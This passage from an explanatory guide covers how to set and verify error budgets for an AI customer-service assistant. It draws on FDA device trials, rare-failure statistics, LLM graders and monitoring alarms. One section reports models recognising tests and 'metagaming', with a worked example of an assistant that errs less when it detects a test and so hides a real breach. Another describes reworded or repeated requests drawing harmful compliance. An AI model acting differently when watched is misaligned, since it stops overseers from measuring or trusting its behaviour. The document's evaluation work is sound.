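The shop faces the same trade-off when it decides how readily the assistant should hand cases to staff. Suppose the policy reserves 5% of cases for staff, and a separate model scores each case on whether it should be handed over. With the middle cut-off, the assistant would keep 640 cases a month that it should have passed on, almost a third of its budget of 2,000 errors. The low cut-off would reduce these missed hand-offs to 300 but add 10,165 needless ones. At $4.50 each, the needless hand-offs would cost about $135 per error prevented, which is worth paying if an error costs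 $300.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

A company that improves a device doesn't always have to repeat the trial. For many devices, the FDA asks whether the new version is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In 2022 the FDA cleared an updated IDx-DR with a new component for judging image quality. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces the manufacturer's comparison, which ran the new version on stored images from the original trial.

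| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| Sensitivity, no result counted as an error | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |
| Specificity, no result counted as an error | 556 of 647 (85.9%) | 553 of 647 (85.5%) |

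The new version has slightly higher sensitivity and specificity, but it found two fewer cases and correctly cleared three fewer people. Both percentages rose because it gave no result for ten more patients, and the calculation excludes patients without a result. The differences are too small to matter much here, but they show why the company had to report all three measures.

Using the same images for both versions removes chance differences between groups of patients, but it biases the comparison against version 2.3. In 2017, staff retook photographs until version 2.0 accepted them or they ran out of attempts. Version 2.3 was tested on the resulting images, and staff could not retake the ones it rejected, as they could have in a real clinic. The opposite bias is possible when developers know the test images well, since they may unintentionally tune a new version to them.

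Larger changes to a system require testing on new patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a later version that works with a handheld camera, which takes one image per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. The company tested this version in a new trial at eight clinics in 2023 and registered the endpoints publicly.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. Five updates that each lowered sensitivity by one percentage point would take it from 87% to 82%, although every comparison looked harmless. A developer should therefore also require each version to meet the original minimum.

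### Updates agreed in advance

Machine learning developers may want to update a model many times a year, too often for a regulator to review each change. The FDA lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, developers can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

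- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, including how the company will manage data, retrain the model and evaluate its performance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the company will reduce the risks

The limits come from the protocol. In a related draft for all medical devices, summarised by the legal news site JD Supra, the FDA asks companies to set acceptance criteria for each modification in advance, so a company can't retrain its model and then decide what performance is acceptable.

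The shop's managers could approve a similar plan. It might let staff reword the assistant's instructions or move to a newer model, provided the new version stays within the 2% and 0.1% limits on an agreed set of test cases and does no worse in Spanish. The plan would not cover letting the assistant change delivery addresses, because nobody has assessed what could go wrong.

### Monitoring a device in use

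Performance can also change without any change to the software. FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice and input data as possible causes, and notes that static benchmarks aren't designed to predict them. Without proposing any rules, the FDA asked hospitals and manufacturers what they measure, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance drops.

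Missed cases are much harder to monitor than false alarms. When IDx-DR refers a patient with healthy eyes, the specialist finds the error at the appointment, but when it clears a patient with disease, the error may go unnoticed until the next screening or until the patient's sight gets worse. To measure sensitivity in use, a clinic has to send some cleared patients to a specialist anyway. At 5% prevalence, examining 1,000 of them would find about seven missed cases, so even a check that large gives only a rough estimate.

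### What carries over to open-ended text

IDx-DR chooses among three outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient image quality. A generative model, which writes text or produces images, does not choose from a fixed list like this. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative models. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

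The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices to draw on. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes one narrow exception from December 2025, a language-model function that works under a clinician's supervision.

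According to Innolitics, the FDA would keep much of the trial method. Developers would set acceptance criteria before testing, and the graders, even if they were language models, would be independent of the developers. The test would cover the finished product as patients will use it, since testing the underlying model alone leaves out the instructions and safeguards around it. The paper also treats errors in both directions as failures. A medical chatbot fails if it reassures someone who needs emergency care or if it sends everyone to the emergency department.

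Sensitivity and specificity still work for decisions with a right answer that graders can agree on. The shop can apply them to the assistant's hand-offs, identity checks and refund approvals, even though these decisions happen in the middle of a conversation.

Three readers can vote on whether a retina shows disease, but voting doesn't work for a conversation about chest pain, where a good answer can take many forms. The FDA suggests judging such answers against the consensus of a panel of clinicians or against a median clinician. The choice matters because half of all clinicians would fall short of the median, and a panel that discusses each case may set an even higher standard.

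Patients can also type almost anything. RAPS (2026), the society for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample. A language model won't always give the same answer to the same question, whereas IDx-DR gave the same result every time for 23 of 24 patients whom researchers photographed ten times each. The model may also change its advice when a patient rewords a question, so a test has to include repeated runs and long conversations.

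A written answer has no single cut-off to adjust either. The shop can instruct its assistant to be more careful about refunds, but it can only find out how many valid claims the assistant then refuses by running a new test. If the shop rents its model from another company, that company may change the model without asking. The FDA raises the same problem for medical devices, whose makers can't easily include another company's updates in their own change plans.

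In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a regulatory specialist at a law firm, objects that the FDA discusses how to test generative devices without explaining how developers should set acceptance criteria. She thinks that question should come first. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the IDx-DR trial, which had no stated reason for using 75% as the figure to rule out.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The trade makes most sense for errors that are common, easy to spot and easy to reverse. If the assistant gives wrong opening hours, reviewers will notice within days and the shop can easily correct them. Rare or silent errors would harm customers for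 months before monitoring detected them, so the shop should test refunds much more thoroughly than opening hours before release.

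## Showing that the budget is met

The number of cases the shop has to read depends mainly on how rare an error it wants to rule out. If reviewers read 500 of the assistant's cases and find no serious errors, the assistant could still be making 600 serious errors a month, six times the limit. To show that it stays within the 0.1% limit, they would have to read about 3,000 cases and find none.

### The rule of three

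If the assistant makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less plausible a clean result becomes. The usual cut-off is 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the shop would need 4,600 cases without a failure instead of 3,000.

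A report of zero failures therefore means little without the number of cases. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an earlier study that found no misgrading, one kind of misconduct, in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, the rate is below about 0.11%. If the shop found no serious errors in 2,800 cases, it would still fall just short of showing that its assistant meets the limit.

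The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, the shop needs 3,000 ÷ 0.8 = 3,750 clean cases.

### When the test finds errors

A test that allows no errors needs the fewest cases, but a good assistant will often fail it. An assistant with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, averages 1.5 serious errors in 3,000 cases, so it would pass only 22% of the time. The shop can allow a few errors if it reads more cases. In each row of the table, an assistant with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass 5% of the time.

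| Serious errors allowed | Cases to read | Chance that an assistant with a 0.05% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 46% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans to read 3,000 cases, finds one error, and then reads another 1,700 to try to meet the second row. An assistant whose error rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. If the shop is willing to extend the test a second time, that chance exceeds 9%.

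For the 2% limit, the main difficulty is that a realistic assistant is so close to it. A clean run of 150 cases would be enough to show a rate below 2%, but an assistant that gets 1.5% of cases wrong would manage such a run only about one time in ten. To give that assistant an 80% chance of passing, the shop has to read about 4,400 cases and allow up to 73 wrong ones. If the assistant's true rate were 1%, about 1,000 cases would do. (Pai's 26,400 images were also the price of telling two similar rates apart.)

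### Rates too low to test

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies the same arithmetic to safety integrity levels. The hours and demands below are enough to show only that a system meets the highest failure rate allowed at each level.

| Level | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Years on one machine, 95% | Failure-free demands, 95% |
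|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 | 30,000 |

A system that acts only on demand is much easier to test than one that runs continuously. Engineers can put a reactor's shutdown software through 3,000 simulated emergencies without waiting for real ones, but they have to test a continuous system for many hours to measure its hourly failure rate.

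Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take on average over a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. The rule of three would require three times as long without a failure.

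Engineers have tried to avoid such long tests by recording how the failure rate falls as they remove faults, then fitting a curve and extending it. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But the last fault to be repaired would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

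Several teams can also write the program separately and combine the versions' outputs by vote. The claimed reliability then depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish this at such low failure rates.

Their argument has an exception: even a very low hourly failure rate can be measured if a system receives few inputs and a tester can run through them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure is about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, but only 16 days for one that receives one a month. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real-time systems qualify, because slow systems usually do more work per input and someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

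Language models fit this exception better than flight software does. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, so a million test conversations take hours or days instead of decades, although judging them is harder than running them.

However, the shop cannot realistically show that it meets its hard limit on leaks of personal data. To show that fewer than one case in a million leaks data, reviewers would have to check 3 million cases, or 30 months of traffic, and find no leak. The shop can respond to every leak it discovers, but it has to rely on the system's design to make leaks that rare, for example by giving the assistant access only to the records of the customer it is talking to.

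### What other evidence can add

Strictly, 95% confidence means that software which didn't meet its requirement would have passed the test at most one time in 20. Ladkin describes it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement, but to work out that chance, engineers also have to state how likely they thought this was before the test.

Suppose engineers have reviewed the code of the small program that checks the shop's refunds, and are 90% sure that it always blocks payments above the purchase price. They assign the other 10% probability to a fault that lets through one such payment in 1,000. The program then blocks all 3,000 such payments in a test. A program with that fault would do this 5% of the time.

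- chance of a fault after the test = (10% × 5%) ÷ (10% × 5% + 90% × 100%) ≈ 0.6%

The code review and the test together support a much stronger conclusion than either does alone. But if the suspected fault lets through one payment in a million, a faulty program would pass the test 99.7% of the time, and the chance of a fault stays at almost 10%. Testing hardly helps with a fault that rare, so any confidence that the program doesn't have it must come from the review.

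Nobody can review a language model's weights and conclude with 90% confidence that it will never pay the wrong amount. Suppose the shop starts with no evidence and treats every rate of serious errors from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, there is about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will also have none, and about a 3% chance that a month of 100,000 cases will have none.

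Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that statistical evaluation is rarely sufficient by itself and usually has to be combined with knowledge of the software's design, which is rarely if ever sufficient by itself either. They think engineers should routinely demonstrate to an assessor that software meets the failure rate its safety function requires, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately. They want engineers who measure software to show that the conditions for measuring it hold.

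### Forecasting rare failures

Developers of language models have an option that makers of flight software lack, which is to make the model fail more often on purpose and calculate back to the normal rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with a method called importance sampling. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference while the model runs, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample answers from this altered model and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

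- estimated failure rate = the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model), divided by the number of answers sampled

Suppose the altered model gives 500 answers, 50 of them harmful, and it was 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce each harmful one. Each harmful answer counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. In tests on five fairly small models, the method generally matched direct measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

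A test that takes only a model's most probable answer to each request can easily miss failures that appear when the request is repeated. Tested this way on 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74%.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change the failure rate. For one request, the model Phi-4 had an estimated failure rate of about one in a million. The researchers had another model reword the request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the worst version had a failure rate of 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the failure rate customers will see.

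Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common in a different way. Developers often have versions of a model from before and after some safety training. The researchers reverse the change that training made to the model's word probabilities and continue past the original version until failures are frequent enough to count. They measure the failure rate at one such setting and how quickly it is changing there, then extrapolate back to the real model's failure rate.

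One test asks a model to write code that compares two secret passwords. The safe version always takes the same time, while a plain comparison can reveal information through its timing. Of 41 estimates checked against direct measurements, 37 were within a factor of three. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of answers to measure directly.

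The largest errors were one estimate about one eighth of the measured rate and another five times too high. Importance sampling did much worse on some of the same tasks. In one case its estimate was about 1% of the measured rate, because the altered model hadn't produced any of the faulty programs that the real one wrote. All the evidence comes from one small model and short pieces of code.

Both methods estimate how often a model fails on a given request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how the risk grows as users send more and more different requests. For each request in a test set, they estimate the probability p of a bad answer, even if none has appeared. They take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line:

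- score = −ln(−ln p)
- ln(share of requests with a higher score) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives the expected probability for the worst request in a much larger set. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, and attackers who adapt to the model will break that assumption.

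An estimate accurate to within a factor of three is good enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but it is too imprecise for the shop, where an estimate of 0.05% could mean a true rate of 0.15%. The first two methods also require the model's weights or its full word probabilities, which a shop that rents its model usually can't get, so they are more useful to the company that trains the model.

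### When a model does the grading

Reviewing 4,400 cases takes more than 700 hours in total if two reviewers each spend five minutes on every case. An automated grader, such as a second language model, saves most of this work, but its mistakes can easily outnumber the errors it is supposed to count.

Suppose the assistant gets 2% of cases wrong, and the grader flags 90% of those but also 3% of the correct ones. The measured error rate is then 2% × 90% + 98% × 3% = 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and most of the flagged cases are correct. If the assistant made no errors, the measured rate would still be 3%.

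*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If sensitivity is the share of wrong cases that the grader flags and specificity is the share of good cases that it passes:

- true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (4.74% + 97% − 100%) ÷ (90% + 97% − 100%) = 1.74% ÷ 87% = 2%.

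The shop can learn the grader's sensitivity and specificity only by having people label a sample of the cases the grader has marked. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how to include the uncertainty from this sample in the final result. (They count a correct answer as the positive result, so their sensitivity is the shop's specificity.) In one of their examples, about 200 human labels give a range ten percentage points wide. That may be good enough to compare two chatbots, but it is too wide to show that a 2% budget is met.

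Suppose the shop wants to measure its 2% error rate to within half a percentage point either way. By Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance, it would need the following numbers of human labels, even if the grader marked every case for free:

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| People only | 3,000 |
| Correction formula, grader flags 3% of good cases | 6,200 |
| Correction formula, grader flags 0.5% of good cases | 1,300 |

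The first grader makes it harder to show that the budget is met, because the true error rate is so low that a small mistake in the grader's estimated false-alarm rate matters a great deal. The shop could still benefit from the grader if it measures the error rate every month, since it can reuse the 6,200 labels as long as the grader's performance stays the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another approach, PPI++, which starts from the human result and uses the grader only to adjust it:

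- estimated rate = rate that people found in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on all cases − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the grader agrees with people. If the grader flags more of the labelled sample than of the other cases, the sample probably contains unusually many errors, so the formula lowers the estimate. With the shop's first grader, the best weight is about 0.38, and about 2,000 human labels would be enough. The labelled cases have to come from the assistant being measured, so the shop can't reuse the labels for a different model.

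A false-alarm rate of 3% is realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. Compared with 164 human labels, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly marked 3 of the 94 others as similar (3%). With a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. For a shop whose grader measures an error rate of 4.7%, the corrected rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to almost 5%.

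Too few labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether models recommended titles that weren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study's grader made 24 mistakes, but its overall rate was only four percentage points from the human one because eight false alarms partly cancelled 16 misses. The human labellers could see the grader's verdict, which may have influenced them, so the shop should hide the verdict from its own reviewers.

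The correction is nearly useless for serious errors. With a true rate of 0.1%, the same grader would flag 3.09% of cases. If the shop estimated the false-alarm rate at 3.1% instead of 3%, it would calculate a negative error rate.

The grader is much more useful as a filter. In a month with 100 serious errors, it would flag 3,087 cases, and reviewers who read them all would find 90 of the errors. If they read the same number of random cases instead, they would find about three. To estimate how many errors the grader misses, the shop can plant known errors among the cases and measure the share it flags, provided the planted errors resemble the assistant's real mistakes.

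### When the cases aren't representative

These calculations describe the cases in the sample, which may differ from the shop's real traffic. As before, suppose the assistant gets 6% of refunds wrong and 1% of everything else, which comes to 2% in ordinary traffic. If refunds make up only 10% of the test cases, the assistant's measured error rate is 1.5%. In a January when they make up 40% of real cases, the true rate is 3%. The shop can correct for this by measuring the error rate for each kind of case and weighting the results by their share of real traffic.

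Weighting can't help with cases that the test left out. Ladkin describes critical software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's records don't contain that combination because nobody uses the mode in normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will keep failing despite its perfect record. Ladkin concludes that past and future inputs must have identical distributions, because a similar one can still include such an exception.

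Past conditions matter as well as past inputs. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

For the same reasons, Ladkin and Littlewood reject a common argument for reusing an operating system in safety equipment. A client may have records of 100 million failure-free hours, over three times what SIL 3 requires, but the operating system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started, and that sequence of inputs will almost certainly never recur. Software is easier to evaluate if it returns to the same state after each use, as some nuclear protection systems do. An assistant also has this advantage if it carries no information from one customer's case into the next.

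The shop can get a representative sample by drawing cases at random from its own traffic. But the result applies only to the period sampled, and a new product or a change in the returns policy can make it out of date.

### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three counts independent cases, and many test sets contain fewer of those than they seem to. Suppose the shop writes 300 test situations and runs each ten times. If all ten runs of a situation always gave the same result, the 3,000 runs would be worth only 300 cases, and a clean test would show a rate below 1% instead of 0.1%. A common approximation covers the range in between:

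- effective number of cases = number of cases ÷ (1 + (cases per group − 1) × correlation within a group)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs give as much information as about 1,600 independent cases, and a test with no failures shows a failure rate below 0.19%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounts for clusters in its margins of error by resampling whole papers, along with all their reviews. The shop could do the same with customers, products or days.

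Clusters also make monthly failures harder to predict from a measured rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of requests, assuming independent requests and fixed conditions. The average is the same without independence, but a forecast for a particular month relies on it. At 0.1%, the shop should expect 100 serious errors a month. If errors are independent, most months will have between 80 and 120. If each fault affects 50 customers before someone fixes it, about one month in seven will have no serious errors and another one in seven will have 200 or more. A month with no serious errors is then weak evidence that the assistant meets its limit.

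### Changes to the model

A test result applies only to the version that was tested. Suppose reviewers find a serious error in case 2,900 and staff correct the instruction that caused it. Staff then have to start the count again. They can't review 100 more cases and report 3,000 with no uncorrected error, because the correction may have caused new mistakes that the earlier cases can't reveal.

The same is true when a vendor replaces the model. The shop could argue that the old version's record should count for, say, 1,000 of the 3,000 cases because the new version is similar, but that number is a judgement that can't be derived from the test data. The shop may also need new labels for its grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a grader's measured accuracy for another model assumes that the grader performs equally well on both models. A new assistant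 that writes more persuasive wrong answers could have a lower measured error rate without making fewer errors.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The model told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) also refers to findings on test recognition and has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

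A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but even a partial effect can hide a breach of the budget. Suppose the shop's assistant makes serious errors in 0.2% of real cases, recognises 60% of test cases as artificial, and makes no serious errors in those. Its measured rate is 40% × 0.2% = 0.08%, which is within the 0.1% limit even though the true rate is twice that. Running more tests of the same kind would make the shop more confident in the measured rate without correcting it.

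Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on test recognition. The card also describes forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Tests built from real work should be harder for a model to recognise than invented ones.

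The shop can do something similar by replaying old conversations against a copy of its order system. Invented customers with names like "Test User" and round-number prices are easy to spot, while real cases contain typos, half-finished requests and odd combinations of products. But the recorded customer can't respond to what the new assistant writes, so someone has to simulate the rest of the conversation, which makes it artificial again.

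Testing with real customers avoids this problem, but the assistant's errors can then affect them. The shop could give the assistant 3,000 live cases and have people check every one. An assistant exactly at the 0.1% limit would make about three serious errors in those cases. If reviewers approved each payment and order change before it took effect, they could stop most of these errors from reaching a customer.

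## Running the budget day to day

People can check every case in a trial of 3,000, but doing so permanently would cost about as much as having staff handle the cases themselves. Once the assistant is live, the shop therefore grades a random sample of finished cases every day. It uses the grades to estimate how much of the error budget is left, raises an alarm if the error rate looks too high, and acts on the alarm. Google warns that without a commitment to act, an objective is just another reporting metric.

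### From a sample to a remaining budget

Suppose the shop grades 200 of the roughly 3,333 cases it gets each day. With two reviewers spending five minutes each on a case, that takes 33 hours of work a day, or more than four full-time jobs. The estimate itself is simple:

- estimated wrong cases = cases handled × wrong cases in the sample ÷ cases graded
- remaining budget = budget − estimated wrong cases

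After 15 days, the assistant has handled 50,000 cases and reviewers have graded 3,000. If they found 75 wrong, about 1,250 of the 50,000 were wrong, and about 750 of the month's budget of 2,000 errors remain. The margin of error is about 280 cases, so the true remainder is probably between 470 and 1,030. At the low end, the shop is using its budget much too fast, and at the high end it is on track. A dashboard that shows only "37.5% remaining" omits this range.

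Recent grades are also provisional. Under the shop's rules, a case reopens if the customer comes back within 14 days, so a refund that reviewers passed on Monday can become an error the following week if the customer reports that the money never arrived.

Google checks its indicators against support tickets. In one of its examples, a day with 40 tickets used none of the error budget, while a day with five used 10% of it. Both days are worth investigating, because the indicator may have missed failures that users noticed on the first day and counted some that they didn't notice on the second. The shop can compare its graded sample with complaints in the same way.

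If the budget resets each calendar month, exceeding it on the 28th has almost no consequences because a new budget starts a few days later. Google prefers a rolling four-week window, which always contains the same number of weekends.

### Google's alert windows

Google's alerts start from how much of the budget a problem may use before an engineer hears about it. Google suggests 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour, 5% in six hours and 10% in three days. Each choice implies a burn rate:

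- burn rate = share of the budget used × length of the period ÷ length of the window
- one hour: 2% × 720 hours ÷ 1 hour = 14.4
- six hours: 5% × 720 hours ÷ 6 hours = 6
- three days: 10% × 30 days ÷ 3 days = 1

The two faster alerts page an engineer immediately, and the slow one opens a ticket for the next working day. The company calls these numbers starting points, but they are now widely used. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, for example, documents a monitoring product that uses the same burn rate of 14.4.

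A simpler alert would fire whenever the error rate over the past ten minutes exceeded the budgeted rate. For a 99.9% service, it could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. Google also pairs each window with a shorter one, a twelfth of its length. The one-hour alert fires only if the burn rate over the past five minutes is above 14.4 as well, so it stops about five minutes after the errors stop instead of an hour later.

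All this works for a web server because it reports the success or failure of every request within seconds. The shop gets results for about 200 cases a day, and only after someone has read them.

| Google's alert | Error rate at which it fires for the shop | Graded cases in the window | Failures expected at exactly 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn rate 14.4 over one hour | 28.8% | 8 | 0.17 |
| Burn rate 6 over six hours | 12% | 50 | 1 |
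| Burn rate 1 over three days | 2% | 600 | 12 |

An assistant exactly on budget has no failures in its hourly sample five times out of six. A single failure among the eight cases gives a burn rate of about 6. Three failures in the same hour would exceed a burn rate of 14.4, but an assistant whose error rate had tripled would produce that many only about once in four days. The five-minute check is even less useful because it covers less than one graded case on average. The three-day alert has enough cases, but it fires at any failure rate above 2%, so an assistant exactly on budget would set it off about two times in five.

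Google has the same problem with services that get few requests. If a service with a 99.9% target gets ten requests an hour, one failure produces a burn rate of 100 for that hour and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. Google's remedies include sending artificial requests, pooling related services and lengthening the window. The shop's assistant is busy, but its graded sample is small enough to cause the same alerting problem.

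### Alarms for 200 cases a day

A daily alarm is more realistic. An assistant exactly on budget averages four failures in 200 cases, and the shop could raise the alarm at nine failures.

| True error rate | Average failures in 200 cases | Chance of an alarm each day | Extra wrong cases before the alarm, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2% | None (false alarm) |
| 3% | 6 | 15% | 220 |
| 4% | 8 | 41% | 160 |
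| 6% | 12 | 85% | 160 |

The alarm catches a tripled error rate on about 85% of days. A rise to 3% takes about a week to show and does more damage in total than a rise to 6%, because it lasts longer. (Google's full set of alerts includes a burn rate of 3 over 24 hours. In this sample that means 13 failures, and an assistant with a tripled rate would reach it on only about two days in five.)

A monitor that raises a false alarm on 2% of days has a nearly even chance of raising at least one a month. Prediction-powered risk monitoring is stricter and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this method on a small question-answering model whose task got harder over time. The true error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the method raised its alarm at about step 500,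 compared with step 530 for an older method. False alarms stayed below the 15% target. The remaining delay of about 220 steps comes from using only a few human labels and keeping a firm limit on false alarms.

The shop can also keep a running total from day to day, adding each day's failures, subtracting six, and never letting the total fall below zero. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches four, one day with ten failures will trigger it, and so will two days in a row with eight, which the simple rule would ignore. With this rule, an assistant on budget triggers a false alarm about once every 12 weeks instead of every seven, and the shop still notices a doubled error rate after two or three days.

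*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) ran two change tests, one of them a cumulative test of this general kind, on a system that reuses stored customer-service answers. Neither test raised a false alarm for AmazonHelp, the brand whose figures were stable. This is encouraging, but it covers only one brand, and the study calls the monitor a prototype. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues more generally for monitoring deployed models with change tests, and adds that an alarm may invalidate earlier accuracy measurements because they describe a system that no longer exists.

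An automated grader can read all 3,333 cases a day, and it is better at detecting a rise in the error rate than at measuring the rate. The grader from the earlier example flags 90% of wrong cases and 3% of correct ones, so it flags about 158 cases a day when the assistant is on budget. If the true error rate rises to 3%, it flags about 187. An alarm based on this count, with the same 2% chance of a false alarm, would catch that rise on about 60% of days, compared with 15% for the human sample. The count doesn't need to be corrected for the grader's mistakes for this purpose, as long as the grader doesn't change.

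The grader has to judge correctness. SREcon's *Observability for LLMs* (2026), a set of conference slides, lists a falling quality score as a sign of trouble, but some quality scores rise when a model starts to fail. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed test sessions in which two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout, began to fail once their prompts included the earlier conversation. Automatic measures of text quality rose as accuracy fell, because the failing models' replies became more alike and still read coherently. An alarm triggered by a drop in those scores would not have gone off.

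No daily alarm works well for serious errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, a daily sample of 200 contains one about every five days. An alarm that goes off at two serious errors in one day would catch a tripled rate on only 12% of days. The shop therefore has to search for these errors by reading the cases its grader flags and counting the payments its refund program blocks.

### When the budget is spent

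The shop has five main choices once the assistant has used up its budget, and it can combine them.

| Response | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the old version | A recent change caused the errors | Removes the improvements too |
| Narrow the uses | The errors are concentrated in a few kinds of case | Those customers wait for staff |
| Send more cases to people | Reviewers can recognise the errors | Needs staff with free time |
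| Switch the assistant off | The errors are severe, or nobody knows the cause | Costs the most |
| Stop changes | The team's own changes keep causing errors | Doesn't repair what is already wrong |

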